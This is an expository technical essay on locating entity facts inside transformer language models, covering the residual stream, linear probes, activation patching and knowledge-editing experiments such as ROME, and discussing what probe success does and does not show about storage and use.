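# Locating Entity Facts Inside Transformers, and Whether Probes Disturb the Model

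## Transformers, entities and probes

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris". An entity fact is a statement that connects a named person, place or thing to an attribute, such as the tower to its city. Training on large amounts of text leaves such facts in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that stay the same from one input to the next. While the model processes a name, some of these facts also appear in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes afresh for each input. To find out where and when this happens, researchers use probes, which are procedures, usually trained, that read a property from a model's activations.

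Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" can illustrate how one works.

### From text to vectors

A program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Most models take their vocabulary of tokens from byte-pair encoding, a procedure that starts from very small units and keeps merging the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text. The resulting list typically holds 50 to 200 thousand tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. Frequent words survive whole. Rarer ones end up in pieces that mean nothing by themselves. The tokenizer of Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta on which much of the probing literature rests, cuts "Eiffel" into "E", "iff" and "el", as Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024),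 in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, point out. The example sentence therefore has eight tokens: The, E, iff, el, Tower, is, in, Paris. (Llama-2 also puts a start marker in front, which the count leaves out.)

Tokenizers nearly always split names. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran two large lists of places and historical figures through the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models, and found that it split 97% of the names into more than one token, with a median of three.

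The model then looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 4,096 in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. The embedding does not depend on neighbouring tokens, so "Tower" has the same embedding here as in "the Tower of London". Some models, including GPT-2, add a second vector that encodes the position, so the starting state at position $i$ is $x_i^0 = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i)$. Many newer models add word order information later, inside the attention blocks.

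### What a layer adds

The model now holds one vector per position and passes all of them through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama-2 and 48 in the largest GPT-2. A layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network). Both work by addition. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ as

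$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell-1}$ is the output of the previous layer, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention output, $m_i^{\ell}$ is the MLP output, and their sum $x_i^{\ell}$ is the layer output. Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_i^k + m_i^k\right)$$

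so the layer output is the embedding plus everything that any block has written at that position so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this decomposition as central, because it lets researchers credit parts of the total to single blocks. It also means that a probe can read three different things at each layer. "Paris" may be readable from the layer output at layer 20 although neither block of layer 20 wrote anything about Paris. The information could have arrived at layer 6 and stayed.

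Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head computes a table of weights

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right)$$

where $Q$ and $K$ are two linear projections of the residual stream and $d_{\text{head}}$ is their width. The entry $A_{rc}$ is the share that position $r$ takes from position $c$. The head adds up a third projection of the vectors in those proportions, and the attention output is the sum over heads.

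The term $M$ is the causal mask. It equals zero where $c \le r$ and minus infinity where $c > r$. Since the softmax exponentiates its input, every later position gets a weight of exactly zero, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. "E" can draw on "The" and "E", while "Tower" can draw on the first five tokens but not on "is", "in" or "Paris". The mask is needed because the model is trained to predict the next token at every position at once. Without it, the model could predict the token after "in" by copying "Paris" from the next position. The mask also means that text after a name cannot alter the vectors at the name.

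The MLP block works on one position at a time:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F\,\sigma\!\left(W_I\left(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1}\right)\right)$$

with two weight matrices $W_I$ and $W_F$ and a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them. Only the index $i$ appears. If the vector at "Tower" already identifies the Eiffel Tower, the MLP can add a component that stands for Paris. It cannot fetch the letters "iff" from two positions back. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe the same division of labour and conclude that MLPs do most of the work of extracting features. The division is a matter of what each block is able to do, though, and attention has some freedom of its own: it can transform what it carries, and Geva and colleagues found heads whose weights map subjects to their attributes.

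These equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before it enters a block. Barez and colleagues note that, for a fixed input, most of this operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights. In GPT-J and Pythia, the MLP takes only $x_i^{\ell-1}$ as input, without the attention output, but the sum has the same form.

A larger departure has come with some recent models, which widen the residual stream itself. In a design called hyper-connections, $n$ parallel streams (usually up to four) replace the single one, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GHC*, write the update as

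$$X_{\ell+1} = H^{\text{res}} X_{\ell} + (h^{\text{post}})^{\top} F(h^{\text{pre}} X_{\ell})$$

Each block $F$ reads a learned mixture of the streams and writes scaled copies of its output back to all of them, while $H^{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams with one another. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family that uses a variant of this design. In such a model, "the layer output at Tower" is several vectors, so anyone who probes it has to state which vector or mixture they used. Most of the early results about entity facts come from GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama-2, which all keep a single stream.

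### Why researchers read a name at its last token

At the position of "E", the model has received only "The E", which could begin any number of names. "Tower" is the first position where the mask lets the model draw on the whole of "The Eiffel Tower". Geva and colleagues chose the last token of the subject because it is the only position in the name that can attend to all the others. Feucht and colleagues similarly note that a model cannot usefully attach facts about Seattle to "Space" before "Needle" arrives, because the text might continue with "Space Jam" or "Space Station". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) identified the same position through experiments, which showed that activations at the last subject token strongly affected the model's answer.

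The pieces of a name still have to be combined at its last token, and only attention can move information between tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows that the weights of some heads in GPT-2 favour attending from "iens" back to "sap", which combines the two halves of "sapiens" at "iens". In the same way, information from "E", "iff" and "el" can reach "Tower", where the MLPs can then process the full name.

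Researchers usually read at the last entity token, with good reason, but there are exceptions. Feucht and colleagues remark that "The", "E" and "iff" may be enough for a model to identify the Eiffel Tower, since so little else begins that way. The best place to read can also be after the text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) recovered the dates of news headlines more accurately from a full stop added after the headline than from its last word. The last token also does not necessarily hold the whole name.

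### The linear probe

To build a probe, a researcher picks a layer, runs the model on many names, and saves the vector $h$ at each last entity token. A linear probe predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of the entries of that vector:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, while the model's own weights stay frozen. For a numerical attribute, $g$ leaves its input unchanged. For a choice among several cities, it is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. For a yes/no property, it is the sigmoid function. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) fitted sigmoid probes separately to layer outputs, attention outputs and MLP outputs to detect when a prompt contradicted what the model had memorised.

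Gurnee and Tegmark's study of geography is the clearest worked case. Their attribute was a pair of coordinates, which for the Eiffel Tower is about 48.9 degrees north and 2.3 east. They stacked the saved vectors into a matrix $H$ with one row per place and the true coordinates into a matrix $Y$, and chose the weights by ridge regression:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \|Y - HW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (H^{\top}H + \lambda I)^{-1}H^{\top}Y$$

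The first term penalises errors and the second penalises large weights, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

With 4,096 weights per coordinate, such a probe can memorise many of its training answers, so a fair test uses entities it was not trained on. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe on part of a list of 39,585 places and scored it on the rest. If the Eiffel Tower is in the second part, its coordinates played no role in fitting $W$, and a close prediction means that the weights learned from places like St. Peter's Basilica and the Caspian Sea also work on the vector at "Tower". A property that passes this kind of test is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of probe can read it from activations on examples outside the probe's training set.

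The usual score is $R^2 = 1 - \sum(y-\hat{y})^2 / \sum(y-\bar{y})^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average $\bar{y}$. On held-out places, the probe scored 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 and 0.91 for the largest. The score rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Barenholtz repeated the measurement on the smallest model and also probed the last token's embedding before the first layer, where $R^2$ was only 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network barely raised the score (0.90 against 0.88), so the linear probe missed little of the location information.

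How much we can conclude from a held-out score depends on what the training and test sets have in common. A random split that keeps the Eiffel Tower out of training still leaves in plenty of other French places. Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one whole country at a time and measured the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to a place's true location than its own prediction did. That error rose from 0.07 to 0.17, where chance is 0.5. When Barenholtz withheld whole continents, the predictions became worse than guessing the average. He also calculated that knowing only a place's country already gives an $R^2$ of about 0.96. The model's median error was roughly 760 kilometres, which is more than the distance from Paris to Marseille. A high score on coordinates is therefore good evidence that the probe can identify a place's country, but weak evidence that it can identify the city.

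The choice of examples matters similarly for yes/no probes. Gurnee and colleagues note that a probe for politicians may learn to pick out people in general if the non-politician examples are random words. Likewise, a probe for "is in Paris" trained only on Parisian landmarks and random nouns might respond to any landmark.

The score also depends on where in the layer the vector comes from. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models. They found that choosing both the layer and the component improved on the final layer output much more than choosing the layer alone. Their probes classified whole texts or images from averaged vectors, so the best location they report may not be the best place to read a fact at a single name.

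### Two questions for every probe

What did the probe supply? Even a linear probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, and it may pick up a rule that owes little to the model. Place names are a good example, because their spelling gives away a lot about where they are. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates of the same places from counts of short letter sequences in their names, with no language model involved, and reached an $R^2$ of 0.61. He calls this the floor, and measures a probe by the share of the remaining distance that it covers:

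$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

With the ceiling set to 1, the largest Llama-2 scores $(0.91 - 0.61)/(1 - 0.61)$, or about 0.77, so its activations clearly add information that spelling lacks. They may add nothing for places within New York City, where the floor is 0.33 and the published probes scored 0.22 on the smallest Llama-2 and 0.36 on the largest. A good score also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may never use a property that a probe reads easily, and only an experiment that changes the activations can settle whether they do.

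A linear probe on saved vectors doesn't change the model's computation, because the model has finished running before the probe is applied. However, the text placed before the name can affect the vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark tried several openings and found that asking the largest Llama-2 for the latitude and longitude made little difference to the probe's score, while ten random tokens lowered it markedly. Earlier text can have this effect because the attention mask lets "Tower" attend to it. Other probes intervene much more, by putting marker tokens around the name, inserting a trained vector where a word would go, or passing the activations to a second language model. If such a probe returns "Paris", the model may have computed the answer only because the added input prompted it, and the vectors at "The Eiffel Tower" may differ from those in the plain sentence.

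## What it means to locate a fact

Suppose a probe reads "Paris" from the vector at "Tower". The claim that the model stores the Eiffel Tower's location there can mean four different things, each of which needs its own evidence.

The fact may be decodable there, in the sense introduced with the linear probe. The model causally uses the fact there if changing the activations changes its answer in the expected way. The model expresses the fact if it answers a prompt correctly. Particular weights store the fact if they supply the link between the tower and Paris whenever the name comes up.

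| Claim | For the Eiffel Tower | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe reads "Paris" from the vector at "Tower" after layer 20 | Score the probe on landmarks it was not trained on |
| Causally used | Copying that vector into a run on "The Colosseum is in" changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" | Change activations and watch the output |
| Expressed | "Paris" is the model's top choice after "The Eiffel Tower is in" | Prompt the model |
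| Stored | Certain weights turn a vector that identifies the tower into one that contains "Paris" | Change weights and watch the output |

The copying test in the second row is called activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with the same two landmarks. The researcher runs the model on the first sentence and saves one component's activation, then runs the model on the second sentence, replacing that component's activation with the saved one.

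### Where the four claims come apart

A probe might read "Paris" at "Tower" after the model's final layer. The model predicts the word after "in" from the vector at "in", and no information can move from "Tower" to that position after the last attention block. So what the probe finds at that point cannot affect the answer. This is common, because the probe scores in Gurnee and Tegmark's work rise until about halfway through the layers and then stay roughly level.

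A probe can also miss a fact that the model stores and uses to answer correctly. The vector at "Tower" might identify the landmark but contain nothing about its city, and a later attention head might look up the city as it copies the vector to "in". The link to Paris would then be in that head's weights. A probe trained on other landmarks could not learn this pairing, so it would fail at "Tower".

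A prompt can also supply an answer that the weights don't store. If the text opens with "In this story the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome", the model may well place the tower in Rome. During that run, "Rome" can be decodable, causally used and expressed. A model can also carry evidence that raises the probability of "Paris" but still give another city a higher probability.

### From a successful probe to a stored fact

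Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the years in which probing produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and they urge care about what anyone concludes from its presence. To get from "a probe succeeds here" to "the model keeps the fact here, and answers from it", one needs at least five premises:

1. The probe's score follows the fact itself and ignores properties that tend to accompany it.
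2. The vector contained the fact before the probe's training labels added anything.
3. Later blocks use that part of the vector when the model answers.
4. What they use is enough to decide the answer.
5. The weights that store the fact lie at the place where the probe, or an intervention, succeeds.

Researchers have tested all of them, and none holds in general.

### Properties that travel together

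A perfect score does not establish that a probe measures the property in its label. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with two scores. Let $T$ be 1 for things in Paris and 0 for everything else, and let $N$ be 1 for famous things. Now compare

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \quad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $s_2$ is 1.5 for the Eiffel Tower, 1 for a Paris bus depot, 0.5 for the Colosseum and 0 for a bus depot in Rome. Both scores rank everything in Paris above everything outside it, so we can't distinguish them by testing whether they rank places in Paris higher. But only $s_2$ would increase if the Paris bus depot became famous.

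Klein measured the size of the problem in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with probes for properties of whole texts. One set of probes predicted whether a restaurant review praised the service. In the training data, opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on reviews in which people had rewritten only the opinion of the food. For Qwen, the rewriting moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service, depending on the probe, even though the probes were statistically equivalent in accuracy. When opinions of food and service were uncorrelated in training, the shift fell to 2–28% among the most accurate probes.

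These were sentiments, not entity facts, but lists of landmarks have similar correlations. Most landmarks in Paris are famous, many have French names, and all are in France. The last correlation matters most for probes of geography.

### Country labels and the map of the world

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the objection themselves. Suppose the vector $h$ at the last entity token contains a separate direction $u_c$ for each country $c$, active only for places in that country, and no other information about location. If these directions are orthogonal and of unit length, a linear probe can use the weights

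$$w_{\text{lat}} = \sum_c \text{lat}(c)\,u_c, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad w_{\text{lat}} \cdot h \approx \text{lat}(\text{country of the place}).$$

If only the French direction is active for the Eiffel Tower, the probe returns the latitude of the middle of France, 46 or 47 degrees north. That is close to the true value of 48.9, even though the model has represented only "in France". The probe learned from its training labels that France lies north of Spain. Barenholtz calculated that knowing the country alone gives an $R^2$ of about 0.96, so a score of 0.91 cannot rule out that the model represents only the country.

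Gurnee and Tegmark's test with withheld countries addresses the objection. When France is withheld, the probe cannot learn from the training labels which latitude to attach to the French direction. They also withheld comparable blocks of their other datasets. The table gives the results for the largest Llama-2, using the same error measure as before, where chance is 0.5.

| Dataset | Block withheld | Error with the block in training | Error with the block withheld |
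|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for a withheld country more than doubles but stays well below chance, so separate country labels cannot fully explain the result. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions, withheld countries tended to appear in the right direction relative to the rest of the map but in the wrong absolute position. They take this as weak evidence that the model represents space and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude.

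They also concede that labels for regions larger or smaller than countries could produce the same result. A probe can learn a direction for "western Europe" from Spanish and Belgian places, and that direction would put the Eiffel Tower in roughly the right area. Regional labels explain the failure of Barenholtz's probes on withheld continents more easily than a single coordinate system for the planet does. Probes for dates do much better on withheld centuries, which may be because a withheld century still has neighbours on both sides, so the probe only has to interpolate.

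The probe might also combine one latitude direction for cities with another for natural landmarks. Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one type of place at a time from the probe's training data, and the error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. The model therefore seems to encode location in much the same way for different kinds of place, whatever form that encoding takes.

### Information that the model does not use

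Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's, to find out whether the model uses the information their probes detect. The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of the smallest Llama-2 has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They held this activation at a series of fixed values while the model completed prompts of the form "was written in 19", and the predicted decade changed for all three works they tried. The model's output can therefore depend on this neuron. But they fixed the neuron at every token, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model normally uses the date represented at the last token of a title to produce its answer.

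The clearest direct comparison of decodability and use across layers comes from images. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes, from one to ten, until it made no errors. The model splits each image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An additional token, CLS, collects information from the others, and the model computes its answer from CLS. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from each type of token, and used activation patching to transfer the same tokens between images with different counts.

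One image contains shapes A and B, and a second contains only A. Copying A's vector from the first run to the second in the middle layers changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. Since A looks identical in both images, its vector must have contained something about the rest of the image, although linear probes could read the count from it only poorly. In the final layers, the probes read the count at the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect.

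Probing and patching also gave different results for the CLS token. Probes scored above 90% on it by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing to the CLS token in the middle layers, so later updates override the patched value.

This result comes from one small model on artificial images, with 20 patched pairs. The model's tokens can all attend to one another, while in a language model the mask keeps later text from reaching "Tower". Still, the result suggests that a late layer where a probe scores best may be irrelevant to the answer, while a middle layer where it scores poorly may be essential. The weak probe scores probably reflect rough information, since in images with four shapes, patching three of them together could move the answer part of the way but never restored the full count.

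### Correct answers that the model does not give

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested whether models state the facts that can be read from their activations. They used PopQA, a collection of questions about subject-relation-object facts, such as where a person was born. They asked each of eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 questions and kept another 1,500 for fitting their probes. They read the vectors at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, rather than at the name.

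A question counted as a failure if the model's top choice among tokens containing a letter or digit was not the first token of the correct answer. The models failed on 358 to 426 of the 500 questions. Ruscio and Thompson then checked whether the correct token had been readable earlier, between 40% and 90% of the way through the layers. To count as readable, it had to outscore a set of up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of correct answers to other questions about the same relation. For a question about a birthplace, the decoys come from other birthplaces, which are also cities, so detecting only that the answer should be a city does not help the correct token outscore them.

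The experiments used three readers. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an intermediate vector. The tuned reader does the same after translating the vector into the final layer's format. The third reader is a probe trained to pick correct tokens over decoys. A control probe had the same design but was trained on randomly chosen answers labeled as correct.

| Reader | Share of failures with a readable answer, across eight models |
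|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2% to 41.8% |
| Tuned reader | 33.3% to 42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2% to 30.8% |
| Control probe | 10.0% to 14.9% |
| All three readers agree | 9.8% to 16.0% |

With eight decoys, a random guess would succeed about 11% of the time, close to the control's success rate. The trained probe beat the control by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model. So the correct answer was decodable for a sizeable minority of the questions the model answered wrongly. The size of this minority and the questions in it depend on the reader, so Ruscio and Thompson speak only of readability under a named reader.

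They explain the failures with the last step of the computation. Let $h$ be the final normalised vector and $W_U[v]$ the output vector for token $v$. The score of token $v$ is $z_v = h \cdot W_U[v]$, and the model picks the correct token $a$ over its strongest rival $b$ only if the margin

$$M = z_a - z_b$$

is positive. The activations can contain usable evidence for "Paris" and still leave this margin negative. Ruscio and Thompson moved $h$ along the direction of the correct token until its support equalled the median for questions the model had answered correctly. This made the correct token win in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size almost never did.

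The edit requires knowing the right answer in advance, so its success does not show that the model already had the answer available. Ruscio and Thompson paired each failure that had a readable answer with an unreadable failure that had a similar starting margin. After the edit, the readable failures recovered less often in all eight models, though the difference was clear in only five. Even when the edit produced the right first token, the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38% of cases.

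Rewording the prompt gives better evidence that the models had the facts. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 questions that it answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. Copying the vector from the successful run into the failing one, three-quarters of the way through the layers, recovered the answer's first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying a vector from a successful run on a different question recovered it in at most 12%. In these cases the weights evidently could supply the fact, and the prompt's format determined whether the model expressed it.

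### Storage and the test by editing

None of these experiments identifies the weights that store a fact. Researchers have usually located a fact by its effect on the output, then confirmed the location by editing the weights there. Meng and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, which corrupts the name in the input and measures how much restoring the original activations at one place brings back the right answer. To edit the weights, they introduced ROME, which adds a rank-one matrix to $W_F$ in one MLP so that the vector for "Eiffel Tower" leads to "Rome".

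Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the first procedure predicts the success of the second. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one through the MLP layers, and edited it with ROME at nine different layers. Their measure of success was the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved:

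$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}$$

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit at that layer. They should have been if editing works best where a fact is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

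These figures should be read with caution because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures of success, a second model, a second dataset and editing methods that succeeded less uniformly. They also changed the task, for instance to erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing did best on a variant in which the model had to give the true answer despite a corrupted name. That task closely resembles tracing itself, yet tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variation.

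Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. Information builds up along the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their view, tracing still shows where activations carry a fact, but this is a separate matter from where an edit will change the answer. Tracing is also coarse. Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time, so the result is a run of consecutive MLPs and not a single layer, as the forum post *But is it really in Rome?* points out.

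Makelov and colleagues offered a mechanism for edits that succeed in the wrong place. An MLP's inner activations have more dimensions than its output, so $W_F$ maps many directions to zero. In the smallest GPT-2 this is true of at least 2,304 dimensions out of 3,072. Let $d$ be one such direction, along which the activations for the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower differ by $\delta$. Let $r$ be a direction that would push the output towards "Rome" but has the same value for both landmarks. Neither one explains why the model answers "Paris" for one and "Rome" for the other, since $d$ never reaches the output and $r$ doesn't distinguish the two. Now patch the Colosseum's value into the Eiffel Tower run along the combined direction $v = (d + r)/\sqrt{2}$. The MLP output changes by

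$$\frac{\delta}{2}\,W_F\,r,$$

which is a push towards "Rome" that the MLP did not produce before. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions of this type that switched the answer, while replacing the MLP's entire inner activation had a negligible effect. They also showed that ROME's edits in the middle layers are approximately equivalent to interventions along a single direction. An edit can therefore install "Rome" in an MLP that had no part in recalling "Paris".

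The problem extends beyond MLPs and single facts. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. An earlier method uses probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and with that method's simple edits, the selected heads did far better than random ones. When Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, the selected heads lost their advantage in steering what the model wrote. Random sets often worked as well, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had a high probe score. When many places work equally well, a successful edit at one of them is poor evidence that the behaviour is located there.

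Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that the result depends on how one locates the fact and judges the edit. They changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes in three models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One set of edits changed components chosen by causal tracing. Another changed the MLP layers where a probe's accuracy for the athlete's sport rises steeply, because they assumed the model looks up the sport there. They then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. As much as 63% of the supposedly erased facts came back after edits guided by tracing, against about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions.

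A possible explanation comes from probes that Guo and colleagues trained on athletes they had not edited and then applied to athletes they had edited. After edits guided by tracing, the probes could still decode the original sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy. The edits had changed the model's output but left the old fact in its activations. So a rise in probe accuracy across layers can be a useful clue to where a fact is stored, at least for a property with three possible values. But the advantage was not universal, since most ways of choosing the components did about equally well when the researchers changed the sport of every athlete in one discipline.

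Tracing is also a poor guide for editing facts without side effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) found that editing methods that rely on tracing often disturbed similar facts that should have stayed the same.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream the correlation was 0.33, because editing kept working well in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a faulty tracing method is unlikely to explain the low correlation in Dream. The high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict the −0.13 that Hase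 and colleagues reported, because they compared facts at a single layer, while these correlations compare layers.

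## Attention, MLP and layer outputs compared

A probe on the layer output may read a fact many layers after a block wrote it, so its success shows only that the fact is available at that position. To narrow down the source, researchers also probe the attention and MLP outputs separately. Each of these probes tests whether the fact can be decoded from what that block wrote.

### One write at layer 5

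Imagine a 32-layer model in which a single MLP, at layer 5, supplies the city of the Eiffel Tower. Let $u$ be a direction of unit length that stands for "Paris". At "Tower", this MLP adds $3u$. No other block adds anything along $u$, and the embedding has no component along it. A probe that measures the amount of $u$ in each output gives these readings:

| Layer | Attention output | MLP output | Layer output |
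|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The last column follows from the sum over blocks:

$$u\cdot x^{\ell} = u\cdot x^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(u\cdot a^{k} + u\cdot m^{k}\right)$$

The probe succeeds on every layer output from layer 5 onwards. The jump in its success between layers 4 and 5 is the useful clue to where recall of "Paris" happens. A researcher who probed only layer 20 would find "Paris" there too and might wrongly conclude that recall happens at that layer.

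Real models are messier. An MLP's output depends on its input, so the MLP at layer 12 might respond to "Paris" by writing "French". A probe trained on that MLP's outputs could predict the city even though the MLP looked up nothing about the tower. An attention head at "Tower" can attend to "Tower" itself and write a second copy of "Paris" into the same stream. Ten MLPs might each add $0.3u$, too little for a probe to detect in any one MLP's output, while the layer output accumulates the full $3u$. A later block can write $-3u$ and remove the fact from the stream.

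Separate probes therefore narrow the search but don't establish which block added which information. To determine this, researchers have to remove or replace a block's output and observe the effect.

### Probing the blocks separately

The pattern in the table appears in practice. Zhao and colleagues, whose probes detect a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory, probed the attention, MLP and layer outputs at the last position of the prompt. In Llama3-8B, the scores for all three rose together until layer 14, where the best probe reached about 90% accuracy. After that, the score for the layer output declined only slightly, while the scores for the attention and MLP outputs fell well below it. They suggest that the later blocks add no further information about the conflict, so the residual stream only retains what it already has.

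In other models, the choice of output has made almost no difference. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) introduced a method for finding the weights within a block that compute a given variable. It freezes the model and trains a mask that switches individual neurons of one attention or MLP block on or off. Training pushes the outputs of the remaining neurons to cluster by the variable's value. A classifier then gives each new output the label of its nearest example, using only one example per label. Finally, the researchers switch off the neurons they found and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

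Lepori and colleagues first applied this to small transformers trained on arithmetic. One model computed $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113, which it could do by squaring both numbers or by multiplying $a+b$ by $a-b$. All the probing methods indicated that the attention block computed the squares. They also ran ordinary probes on both the residual stream and the updates that the blocks write to it, and got extremely similar results. But this model had only one layer, so almost nothing could accumulate in the stream before the block wrote to it. The result gives little reason to expect the same agreement at layer 20 of a large model, and the variables were not entity facts.

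Lepori and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 Small show how the outputs can differ. The choice between "is" and "are" depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. Switching off the neurons found in the attention block of layer 6 impaired this choice most, but probing accuracy also rose for every MLP after layer 6. Since an MLP processes each position separately, they infer that attention had moved the information to that position and the later MLPs were reading it from the residual stream. Ordinary linear probes reached their maximum accuracy early and stayed there, so they could not have singled out layer 6.

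Splitting the attention output into its heads can make information easier to read. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained probes to recognise which relation connects two names, such as parent and child. The probes used activations from just before the model produced the second name, and each chose among five relations after being trained on five examples of each. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes reached 86.8% on the undivided attention features, 85.9% on the MLP features and 91.1% on the separate contributions of the heads. The gap was larger in Qwen3 4B, where the corresponding figures were 75.1%, 80.4% and 89.7%. Part of the gain may come from feature selection, because the probes used a preselected set of features and splitting by head gives many more to select from.

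Popovič and Färber also isolated what the heads drew from the last token of the name mentioned first. Accuracy fell to about 65%, or 60% with the heads added together. Much of the evidence about the relation seems to come from other words, since the model cannot tell from "Jackie Shroff" alone whether the text will name his child or his employer.

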